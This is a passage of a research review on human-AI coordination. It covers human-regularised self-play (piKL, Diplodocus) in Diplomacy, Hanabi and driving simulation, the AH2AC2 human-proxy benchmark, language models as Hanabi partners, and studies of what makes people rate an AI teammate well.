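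The penalty limits how far the agent can stray. Copying the anchor incurs no penalty, so any departure has to raise the score by at least as much as the penalty it incurs. If scores can differ by at most $D$, the KL term cannot exceed $D/\lambda$. This bound is loose. With Diplomacy scores between 0 and 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, it would still allow an agent to always play a move that people make once in 22,000 turns.

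The measured results are better than this bound suggests. In Diplomacy, piKL with $\lambda=0.1$ predicted human orders as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With $\lambda=0.001$, it scored higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders better. DORA predicted only 29.1% of the orders people gave to individual units, and the agent trained with frozen human proposals predicted 37.8%.

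A little planning can even make a clone more human-like. In chess, tree search that starts from a human clone has much the same effect as a KL penalty. Search raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated about 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated about 1100. The gain is probably larger for strong players because they look further ahead, which a clone that only recognises positions cannot reproduce.

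### Why Diplodocus assumes a mix of players

Bakhtin and colleagues built piKL into DORA's training loop in place of regret matching and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. The human anchor stays fixed throughout training. They also replaced the single $\lambda$ with a range of values, because human players differ in how carefully they choose their moves.

Suppose people make two moves equally often, but one of them lowers the expected score by 0.1. A player with $\lambda=0.01$ almost never makes the worse move, while one with $\lambda=0.1$ makes it 27% of the time. The Diplodocus-High version of the agent trains with an even mix of these two values, so it would predict the worse move about 13% of the time. If that move lowered the score by 0.5 instead, the agent would predict it only 0.3% of the time, while a clone would still make it half the time. The agent can therefore allow for ordinary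 human mistakes without relying on people to make huge ones.

The agent then chooses its own orders with a low $\lambda$. The other players don't know which player is Diplodocus, so it assumes they will treat it as one more player from the mix. Once it has predicted their orders, it gains little by copying their errors. Its $\lambda$ is 0.0001 on every turn except the first, when it uses 0.01 to vary its openings as people do.

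Either simpler assumption would cause problems. If the agent assumed that everyone had a very low $\lambda$, it would plan for players who hardly care what people usually do, much as DORA does. If it assumed that everyone played exactly like the clone, it would learn to rely on blunders that real players rarely make.

### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each agent played 50 games against six people, who knew that one of the seven players was a program but not which one. Hourly pay reduced their temptation to collude. The table also shows the agents' results when programs from a varied pool filled the other six seats. An equal share among seven players is 14.3%, and each ± is one standard error.

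| Agent | With programs | With people | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1% | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1% | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 18% ± 1% | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1% | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks adjust for the strength of each player's opponents and leave out anyone with fewer than five games. Diplodocus was clearly among the stronger players, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it is better than the best humans. An administrative error also ended some of the first 80 or so games too early.

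Human data made a clear difference. Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, a gap of nearly three standard errors of the difference. DORA did not fail completely, though, since its score was close to an equal share.

The evidence that a penalty works better than a best response to a clone is weaker. Diplodocus-High's lead of 4 points in games with people is smaller than its standard error of 5.7. Its lead in games with programs was 10 points, but five of the eight programs in the pool planned with the same method as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it.

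Three expert players reviewed seven games played by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three named one of the Diplodocus agents both the strongest and the one they would most like as an ally, but they disagreed about which, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak. They said the best response to a clone offered support to almost everyone, often in ways that made no sense. One expert thought DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what people would do and did not account for their desire for revenge.

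### Cicero and the need for human language

Unlike Diplodocus, which plays without messages, Cicero plays the full game, where players negotiate in writing before they give their orders. Meta introduced Cicero in 2022, and it combines a language model with strategic planning. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) lists it among the systems in which regularisation towards human play made agents fit people's conventions better.

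Human data is indispensable here, because an agent trained without human text could not understand proposals or make them. Even the small landmark language has thousands of possible codes, and English has far more words and ways to combine them. Nothing in the rules of Diplomacy connects the word "support" to a support order. Other-play and off-belief learning would not help, because they work by removing arbitrary meanings, and almost all word meanings are arbitrary.

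Imitation alone is not enough either. A Diplomacy player who understands an offer of alliance must still plan ahead to judge whether to accept it.

### Regularised play in Hanabi

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied piKL to two-player Hanabi in three steps. They began with a clone trained on about 235,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. The clone averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself. They then had it plan with piKL at four penalty strengths and trained a new model on the resulting games. Paired with itself, this model averages 21.81 to 22.66 points depending on the penalty strength, so it can represent players of different skill.

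The second step trains an agent as a best response to that model, again with a penalty. An ordinary best response can discover an odd move that happens to make the model do something useful, because the model has no sensible reply to moves it has never seen. A person would only be confused. The new agent therefore picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a),$$

with $\lambda=0.1$. If people make one move 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, the agent chooses the rare one only if it is worth at least $0.1\times\ln 50\approx0.39$ points more.

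In the third step, the trained agent searches ahead before each move, mainly to catch severe mistakes in positions it has not practised. The anchor is now the agent's own policy, and the penalty is strong enough that the search changes the policy's choice only when the difference in value is large.

The researchers recruited 56 testers. Each was to play one game with a human expert, one with the new agent and one with an ordinary best response to the original clone. Nobody knew who their partner was, and a team that lost all its lives scored zero. The total in the table includes two newcomers who don't have a separate row.

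| Testers | With a human expert | With the best response to a clone | With the piKL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents did better on average than the human experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours. The piKL agent's 2.6-point lead over the experts is about 1.4 standard errors if the games are treated as independent, so it is suggestive at best. Experts did much better with each other, probably because they share a few well-known sets of conventions. The training data came from a site that few of the experts use.

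The two agents performed too similarly to tell apart, so Hu and colleagues invited experts to play up to 20 games, alternating between the agents. Teams averaged 22.23 with the piKL agent and 21.21 with the other (p = 0.097). They reached a perfect score in 32% of games with the piKL agent and 23% with the other (p = 0.058). As in Diplomacy, the penalty seems to help, but the evidence that it improves on a best response to a clone is not conclusive.

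### Half an hour of driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky used the penalty to teach simulated cars to drive among people. Their agents earn a reward only for reaching a destination, and the anchor is a clone of 30 minutes of recorded driving. The training loss combines the usual PPO loss with the penalty:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \lambda=0.06.$$

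The two policies are in the opposite order from piKL's penalty. The term $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ mainly penalizes an agent for doing what people never do, while $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$ mainly penalizes it for never doing what people do. In the earlier example with $\lambda=0.01$, piKL's penalty gives the common human move a probability of 0.04%. Subtracting the reversed penalty from the expected score instead gives it about 9%. The piKL researchers report that the exact form of the penalty mattered less in their applications than having a reasonable one.

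To test coordination, Cornelisse and Vinitsky had one agent drive among replayed recordings of human drivers. In 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on, plain self-play agents collided with copies of themselves in 8.9% of cases and with the recordings in 27.3%. Agents trained with the penalty did so in 6.4% and 14.7% of cases. The clone collided with the recordings about as often (14.4%) but reached its goal only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the agent trained with the penalty.

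*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) follows up on this work by measuring how much human driving data the method needs. It used a much faster simulator, which gave the agents about 63 years of simulated driving. The agents' reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, whereas the self-play driving program of Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues needed nine separately tuned reward terms. The table shows the results among recorded drivers.

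| Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly reduced them further. An imitation-based system trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The regularised agents also drove less aggressively. They kept larger gaps, yielded at junctions and took an average of 64 timesteps to finish, compared with 38 for plain self-play. In 2% of their at-fault collisions, a vehicle's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for plain self-play.

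As in the earlier driving tests, the recorded drivers could not react to the agent. The method also performed worse where coordination was hardest, and its at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in 200 scenes chosen for difficult interactions.

SPACeR, a related method from 2025, uses a far larger anchor, trained on all 500,000 scenes of the same driving dataset. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that SPACeR also replays recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, which makes it hard to tell how much of its success comes from the anchor.

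Human data can also yield explicit rules. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters in which one person controlled a car and another controlled a pedestrian who wanted to cross its path. In successful pairs, the players made it clear early who would go first, one yielded while the other went ahead, and the one with the better position or speed usually had priority. The researchers gave these principles to language models and used the results to train a faster program for live play. With human partners, this program scored nearly four times as much as a baseline program and 43% more than pairs of people. The study shows that the rules are useful, but it does not test whether adding them to self-play helps, because the agents did not learn by self-play.

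### Data, inherited errors and the choice of λ

Thirty minutes of driving is a small amount of human data, but the figure leaves out the simulated roads, starting positions and destinations, which also come from recorded traffic. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs a large dataset. The two tasks probably differ so much in the data they need because a driving agent can learn steering and safety from the reward and needs human data mainly as a guide to style, while a Hanabi agent has to learn what many different hints mean to people.

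Recordings also contain errors. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's data, replaying the recorded actions takes the car off the road more than 12% of the time, partly because the dataset gives only positions and speeds, so the researchers had to infer the steering. Self-play corrects much of this error but not all. When driving among recorded drivers in unseen scenes, plain self-play agents left the road 7.0% of the time and regularised ones 9.3%, and the rate rose with the strength of the penalty. In the 2026 study, agents trained with 30 minutes of data also left the road more often, which almost cancelled out the drop in collisions, so the share that reached the goal safely barely changed.

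A weaker penalty passes on fewer errors, but it may fail to select the human convention. Suppose people pull the left of two levers 90% of the time, and an agent trains with a copy of itself under piKL's penalty. If its copy pulls left with probability $p$, the levers are worth $p$ and $1-p$, and training can settle only where

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=9\,e^{(2p-1)/\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is above about 0.18, the only solution is to pull left nearly always. At $\lambda=0.1$ there is another stable solution, in which both copies pull right more than 99.9% of the time. A pair that starts below about $p=0.36$ converges to it, because the penalty is too small to outweigh the reward for matching the copy. Starting self-play from the clone instead of from a random policy would avoid this outcome.

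A value of $\lambda$ that works in one game cannot be copied directly to another, because $\lambda$ is measured in units of score. A Hanabi game is worth up to 25 points and a Diplomacy game at most 1, so $\lambda=1$ in Hanabi corresponds to 0.04 in Diplomacy. The best value also depends on the partner. A beginner may need an agent that stays close to common play, while an expert can follow a stronger, less common move. Hu and colleagues suggest adapting the penalty to each person over repeated games, but none of these agents does this.

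## Tests with human proxies and with people

Studies of the remedies in the last three sections mostly used different test partners. In Hanabi alone, the partners were board game players, website experts and several kinds of program, so a higher score in one study may only reflect an easier partner. Dizdarević and colleagues designed the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, or AH2AC2, to test every method with the same partners and scoring.

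### The same partners for every method

The partners are four human proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. The researchers trained them to imitate human play in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, then used regularised self-play to make them more robust.

The organisers keep the proxies on their own server and withhold most of the recordings. Entrants may train on 3,079 released games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. They register an evaluation in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies. This stops them from tuning an agent to the proxies' quirks, and the small dataset favours methods that need few recordings.

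| Method | Human games used | Two players: mean | Median | Three players: mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | Released | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Self-play with a human penalty | Released | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
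| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| Clone | Released | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Best response to a clone | All | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |
| The proxies themselves | All | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

These are the AH2AC2 challenge's opening scores from 2025, which the organisers also list online. Later entries can change the ranking.

Off-belief learning scores highest in the two-player game without using any human data. The researchers had no trained off-belief agent for three players, so the method is missing from the right-hand side of the table. Fictitious co-play, which did well with people in Overcooked, scores only 14.01 here, although its pool held 144 partners from 36 training runs. That fits the earlier point that Hanabi has too many conventions for a pool to cover.

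Small differences in the table mean little because the fictitious co-play and self-play rows each come from a single training run. A thousand games are enough to measure one agent's score precisely, but an agent from another run might score differently.

### Why means and medians differ

The challenge counts lost games as zero. If a team loses a share $z$ of its games and averages $m$ in the rest, its mean score is

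$$(1-z)\,m.$$

Other-play has a median score of 19 and a mean of 13.91. If its finished games average 20 points, it must lose about 30% of all games. Fictitious co-play has almost the same mean but a median of 16, so it probably loses fewer games and scores less in those it finishes. If its finished games averaged 17 points, for example, it would lose about 18% of all games. The clone's median is 0, so at least half of its games scored 0.

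Other-play would therefore probably move up the table under the lenient scoring that Hu and colleagues used with the board game club.

### Fifty-four times as much data

In the table, the best response to a clone averages 19.41 when the clone learned from the released two-player games and 22.59 when the clone learned from all the two-player games, about 54 times as many. The second score is within 0.2 points of what the proxies achieve themselves, so the method can produce an agent that coordinates with them almost perfectly. Most of its shortfall in the challenge comes from having too few recorded games.

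The extra data also reverses the main result, with off-belief learning beating the best response by 1.6 points when recordings are scarce but losing by the same margin when they are plentiful. The challenge is good evidence that off-belief learning beats current ways of using a small dataset, but not that human data is unnecessary. Dizdarević and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call for methods that make better use of a few thousand games.

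Even a very poor clone can be a useful practice partner. The clone trained on the released games averages 2.12 with the proxies, yet an agent that practised with a clone trained on the same games averages 19.41. Self-play with a human penalty, using those games, averages less in the two-player version (12.76) but more in the three-player version (14.03 against 11.89), so the challenge does not show which method is better.

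The score of 22.59 probably overstates how well the agent would do with people. The proxies also began as clones of the full dataset, so the agent practised with a partner much like the one it was tested with. Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked agents had the same advantage, and their lead shrank when they played with people.

### How human are the proxies?

Fukushima and Puphal observe that researchers increasingly test with clones of human players because testing with people is expensive. Clones can replace people in these tests only if they respond as people would, and Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways whether they do.

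They first measured how often a proxy's most likely move matches the human move in games held back from training. The two-player proxies match 63% of moves and the three-player proxies 43% to 44%. The extra self-play lowered the two-player proxies' accuracy by 3 and 8 percentage points compared with the original clones, but it made the proxies much steadier. When paired with themselves, the three-player clones scored zero in 66% and 76% of games, while the finished proxies did so in less than 0.4%.

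People often have several reasonable moves, so perfect accuracy is not a sensible target for the proxy. In the two-player game, the human move is among the proxy's four most likely choices 95% of the time.

The proxies also resemble people in two habits. When a hint is available, people in the two-player recordings give one 47% of the time, and the proxies do so 45% and 48% of the time. People and proxies also know about the same amount about the cards they play. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the proxies share human conventions. These averages are too coarse to show it, because two players can give equally many hints and mean different things by them.

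All the recorded players follow hanab.live's written H-group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this still leaves plenty of variety, because players learn different conventions and combine them according to their skill. But that variety doesn't include people who have never read them.

The recordings may also over-represent successful games. The released two-player games average 23.37 points and none scores below 13, whereas the hanab.live players in Fukushima and Puphal's study averaged 18.52. Bard and colleagues had noted that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases such data. A proxy trained on few games that went wrong has little chance to learn how people play after mistakes.

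The proxies may also be unable to adjust to a partner who doesn't know the conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that a proxy's behaviour can change during a game even though its network is fixed, because its moves depend on the whole history of the game, including any odd moves by its partner. However, both players in every recorded game know the conventions, so the data contains no examples of a person working out what an outsider means.

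The proxies had not yet played with people when the challenge appeared. Dizdarević and colleagues call games with people the ultimate validation and leave them to future work.

Overcooked proxies are trained on far less data. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still built theirs from the games that Carroll's group recorded in 2019. The clone that served as the test partner learned from five games in each of four kitchens and three in Forced Coordination, so it can reflect only a handful of people.

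Tests with proxies can still show which of two agents works better with people. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, a 2026 paper on Overcooked, compares a new method with an earlier one, HiPT. The new agent scored higher than HiPT with a human proxy, and its teams with people scored 22% to 47% higher than HiPT's.

### The same methods with people

Separate studies have also tested several methods from the challenge in Hanabi games with people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes one of these, an internal contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in which seven agents played with 21 people they had never met.

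Kantack's own agent, Cyclone, had the highest average score, 16.5 points, which was 4 more than an off-belief agent. Cyclone rates each possible move by 12 hand-picked factors, such as whether a hint singles out a playable card. Kantack first tuned the weights of these factors to reproduce 376 of his own decisions, and the resulting clone matched 64% of them. He then tuned a second set of weights to score well when playing with that clone.

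The second version learned to compensate for its partner's weaknesses. It discards more often than the clone, probably so that the person, who is worse at choosing discards, can discard less. It singles out playable cards more reliably than the self-play version, but it is less likely to treat a card its partner singles out as playable, because people often single out cards that aren't.

The next table compares the average scores. The self-play and other-play results with people come from the board game club. The result for the best response to a clone comes from Hu and colleagues, who used 56 testers and a clone that learned from a different website.

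| Method | With the challenge's proxies | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 10.16 | 9.15 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 15.75 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | about 12.5 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 (22.59 with all the data) | 16.7 |

The columns rank the methods differently, and off-belief learning falls from first to third. The studies used different versions of the agents and different people. The board game club's teams also kept their points after a loss, while the 56 testers' teams did not, so the right-hand column is not a fair ranking either.

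The drop for off-belief learning is still large enough to matter. Weak human play can explain some of it, since few people would score 22 with each other, but Cyclone scored 4 points higher with the same 21 people. Cyclone had practised with an imitation of a person, but its designer had also written a common human convention into its factors, so the practice may not explain the whole difference.

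### Language models as partners

A language model has been trained on text about Hanabi and its conventions, so it starts with some of the background that a self-play agent lacks. Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, without extra training. It averaged 5.43 points in the two-player game when the prompt described only the current position. Adding a description of the H-group conventions raised the average to 9.91, but the median was 0 in both cases.

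The model did much better with three players, averaging 14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them. The 14.62 is the highest average among the three-player entries limited to the released data, but the model played only 100 games instead of 1,000. The standard error is probably close to 1 point, which is more than the model's lead over self-play with a human penalty (14.03).

How researchers present the game to a model greatly affects its score. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. With a simple prompt, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in their two-player games, compared with 6 in an earlier benchmark, SPIN-Bench. Teams in the 2026 study kept their points after losing the last life, so the 14.2 is not comparable with the challenge's 5.43.

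Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally scored above 13 points and other models below 10. The best reached 15 to 18, depending on the prompt and number of players, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. Most reasoning models did better when the prompt listed each card's possible identities and told the model to calculate probabilities, but almost all the other models did worse with this longer prompt. The models date from 2025 and played only ten games at each team size, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

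Ramesh and colleagues also mixed different language models in one team. These teams scored between the weaker and the stronger model's scores with their own copies. Mixed teams of self-play agents often score far below what either agent scores with its own copies. Language models probably do better because they learned from similar human text, so they have fewer private conventions that conflict. Lenient scoring also helps, because one fatal misunderstanding doesn't erase the whole score.

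Misunderstandings still happen. In an example from Hayler and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 played a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. The yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, now useless, which an earlier hint had marked as a 1. It also held a playable red 1 that it had no information about.

Gemini gave the hint "1" to point out the red card, which depended on GPT-5.2 noticing which card was newly marked. GPT-5.2 instead reasoned that both marked cards must be playable and played the yellow one, which cost the team its only life. Its reasoning follows a principle players call Good Touch, that a hint should mark only cards the team will eventually play, but Gemini's hint broke that principle. Relying on a human convention can therefore hurt when the partner does not follow it.

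*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary language models can play the full game of Diplomacy, including messages, without special training. A model with 24 billion parameters finishes games reliably, and larger models play better. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned for the version without messages and compares it with Cicero and other programs. Neither these Diplomacy tests nor the Hanabi tests above paired a language model with a person, so they don't show how well people would work with one.

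### Same score, different partner

Scores also don't measure much of what people think of a partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two agents. One was other-play with card prediction, at the time the best learned agent for cross-play, and the other was SmartBot, the hand-written program from Bard and colleagues' tests. Participants didn't know which agent they were playing with, and the order varied.

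The researchers expected the learned agent, other-play, to score higher and to be preferred by the participants. They found no significant difference in score (p = 0.709), but with only 29 people and widely varying results, this does not prove that the two agents are equally good. Of the five people whose total scores differed most between the agents, four scored higher with other-play.

The preferences were much clearer. Participants favoured SmartBot on all seven questions that compared the agents as partners, including which they trusted more, which they understood better and which understood them better. The only question without a clear preference was about mental effort. Some found the learned agent undemanding because they had given up on it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away," after the agent ignored several hints.

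Three participants reached an excellent score of 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with other-play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who rated themselves experienced judged the other-play agent much more harshly than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts play by recognising familiar situations, which they can't do when a partner's moves fit no pattern they know. They also note that other-play assumes a partner trained to meet strangers, whereas human players usually agree on conventions beforehand and discuss their games afterwards.

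An agent playing with people has good reason to interpret hints as "play this". *The Convention Gap* (2026) examines recorded games between people and a rule-based agent called Full, which interprets hints this way. The cards Full played succeeded 16.9 percentage points more often than the hints' literal content would predict. An agent that takes the same hints literally will often leave those cards unplayed, and its human partner may feel ignored.

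### What predicts a good rating

The 2021 study compared only two agents, so it could not show whether people dislike learned partners in general. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) followed it with a much larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. They had 241 people play four games with each of two agents, drawn at random from a set of eight, and counted only the last three games with each. The set included three off-belief agents, other-play, SmartBot and an agent that moves at random. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score.

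After each set of games, participants rated the agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities, and the researchers summed the ratings. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above SmartBot, so people can prefer a learned agent as a partner, which the earlier study had left in doubt. Participants rated other-play about the same as SmartBot, whereas the mostly experienced players in 2021 had strongly preferred SmartBot.

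The researchers then checked which measurements predict the ratings. The table gives correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Measurement | All agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the person and agent together | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Agent's score with its own copy | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Agent's score with others trained by the same method | – | 0.234 |
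| Agent's score with unrelated programs | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| Link between one player's move and the other's next move | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |

When the random agent is excluded, the score people achieved explains only about 4% of the variation in their ratings ($0.203^2$). The link between successive moves explains about 11%. Siu and colleagues found no measurement that predicts the ratings well.

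The exact order of the measurements should not carry much weight. Removing one agent changes the correlation for variety from slightly negative to one of the highest in the table. Measurements that describe the agents themselves have only one value per agent, so a different set of eight agents could produce a different order.

Contrary to a common assumption, doing well with many other programs is a poor sign that people will enjoy playing with an agent. Other-play had the highest average with unrelated programs, 16.4 points, and an agent trained by Lucas and Allen's Any-Play method came second with 16.1, but people gave both low ratings. The level-4 off-belief agent averaged only 13.5 with the same programs and was among the best liked.

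Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. The information available to the agent already showed that the card was unplayable in 43% of the plays they flagged, and that it was playable in 13% of the discards they flagged. These errors make up about 1% of moves or less for every agent except the random one, but people evidently notice them.

Siu and colleagues suggest training agents both to score points and to avoid moves that look irrational. This could sometimes lower their scores, because a move that looks like a mistake can help several turns later. They mention AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which commentators first took for an error.

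### Cooperation ratings and adaptation in 2026

People also rate artificial partners below human ones, but the size of the difference depends on the agent. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: a person, a rule-based agent called Piers that was derived from human play, and a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers. The students found out whether a partner was human only after their games together, just before rating that partner.

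Rated from 1 to 6 on how cooperative they seemed as partners, the person averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. The person scored slightly higher than Piers (d = 0.23, measured in standard deviations), and the learned agent scored far below both (d of about 1.2). The three ranked in the same order on statements about feeling like a team.

The learned agent had trained with a single rule-based partner rather than a copy of itself, so its low rating is only indirect evidence about self-play. Agents trained this way usually do well with that one partner and badly with others, so the cause is probably similar to that of self-play failures. The study supports the earlier finding that rules taken from human play make a partner easier to work with. Because the students knew by then which partners were programs, prejudice could explain some of the small difference between the person and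 Piers, but not the large difference between the two programs.

Two games leave little time to get used to a partner. In the 2021 study, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second (p = 0.009), which Siu and colleagues attributed to people learning. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) followed people for longer in a demonstration of their experiment software, *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*. They used the Cramped Room kitchen from Overcooked and an agent trained by ordinary self-play. After exclusions, 23 people played 20 rounds with the agent, and 18 pairs of people played 20 rounds together.

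The human pairs improved steadily, but the human-agent teams did not improve significantly. These teams stayed well below the 7.5 dishes per round that the agent averaged with a copy of itself, so they had room to improve. Over time, the people delivered more of the dishes themselves and left more of the onions to the agent, but this had no visible effect on the score.

McDonald and Gonzalez think the agent can do most of the work alone, which hides what the person learns. The agent's fixed behaviour may also matter, since only the person could adjust, whereas both members of a human pair can. The study cannot separate these explanations. It was a small demonstration that recruited the two groups separately, and it used a kitchen where self-play agents have little trouble coordinating with each other.

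## What the failures show about models of humans

Team scores can't show whether an agent that fails to coordinate with people has any model of humans, because a team can fail for many reasons. Researchers have found more direct evidence by measuring how well agents predict recorded human moves and by searching agents' internal activity for information about their partners.

### Predicting human moves

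In a typical prediction test, a program receives a position from a recorded game and gives each available move a probability. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss. If $h_t$ is the game so far and $a_t$ is the move the person then made, the loss over $N$ moves is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln \pi(a_t\mid h_t).$$

A program that gave probability 1 to every human move would have a loss of 0. If the loss is $L$, then $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the program gave to the human moves.

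Carroll and colleagues used this measure on the games that people had played with their Overcooked agents. The clone and the human proxy predicted people's moves reasonably well. The self-play and population-trained agents predicted them poorly, and were the most likely to give almost no probability to what the person did. A single such mistake can make the loss enormous, so the researchers raised every probability below 0.001 to 0.001, which caps the loss at about 6.9 per move. The reported losses are therefore lower than the true ones, especially for the self-play and population-trained agents.

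Carroll and colleagues conclude that self-play agents expect a partner like themselves, so they effectively use a bad model of the human. This makes sense as a description of the partner the agents are suited to, because one policy controls both cooks in self-play and the agent therefore trains with a copy of itself. But nothing in the training requires the agent to predict its partner, and its behavior would suit a copy of itself whether or not its network represents a partner at all. The coupled planner had an explicit partner model, but that model was wrong.

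Results from Diplomacy show that an agent can get stronger without playing less like people. Bakhtin and colleagues tested policy networks without search and counted how often each network's most likely order matched the human one. DORA and the version that started from human play drifted away from people. Diplodocus-High kept its accuracy high while its score rose against six copies of HedgeBot, a program that plans with networks trained on human games.

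The version that started from human play is the most informative case. Its network began as an imitation of people, so it contained a model of them at the start. Self-play then changed the moves it chose. The accuracy test can't show whether the network lost its information about people or just stopped using it to choose moves.

Even DORA, which never saw a human game, predicts people's orders better than chance. It matches the human order 29.1% of the time, while a random choice among a unit's 26 or so valid orders would match about 4% of the time. DORA does better because it and the people were trying to win the same game, in which some orders are good for any player.

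### Good predictors that play badly

The Hanabi challenge includes an optional prediction task that uses human games the organisers keep private. The table shows the two-player results next to the scores with the human proxies.

| Method | Score with proxies | Loss | Typical probability of the human move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, released games | 2.12 | 0.86 | 42% |
| Self-play with a human penalty | 12.76 | 0.96 | 38% |
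| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 1.33 | 26% |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 3.52 | 3% |
| Best response to a clone, all games | 22.59 | 5.00 | 0.7% |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 7.81 | 0.04% |
| Best response to a clone, released games | 19.41 | 10.82 | 0.002% |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 | 0.0003% |

Among the seven methods that used the released games or no human data, predicting well is almost unrelated to scoring well (the rank correlation is about −0.2). The clone predicts best but scores worst. The best response to that clone scores second highest but predicts worse than all the others except self-play.

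The clone does well on the prediction task because every position comes from a real human game, so, unlike in play, it never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The released two-player games last 65 moves on average, or about 33 per player. A clone that chose the human move most of the time could still lose a life on one in ten of its moves, and it would then lose all three lives in about 65% of games, even with a perfect partner.

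The best response has the opposite problem, because a good partner often does something different from what the person would do. Suppose a person in Overcooked fetches onions 90% of the time, and the team does best when the other cook fetches dishes. An agent that had learned this perfectly would fetch dishes, so a test that treated its choice as its prediction of the person would score it as wrong 90% of the time. Kantack's Hanabi agent, which discarded more often than the clone it had practised with, is a milder example.

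The loss therefore measures how human-like an agent's own moves are, not what information the agent has about its partner. Dizdarević and colleagues present the task as a test of human-like behaviour and note that playing well with people does not guarantee accurate prediction.

The loss also depends heavily on how confident the predictions are. A player in two-player Hanabi never has more than 20 possible moves: five cards to play, five to discard, five colours to hint and five ranks to hint. A program that gave every possible move the same probability would have a loss of at most $\ln 20\approx3.0$. Even the best response trained on all the games, which coordinates almost as well as the proxies, has a higher loss than random guessing.

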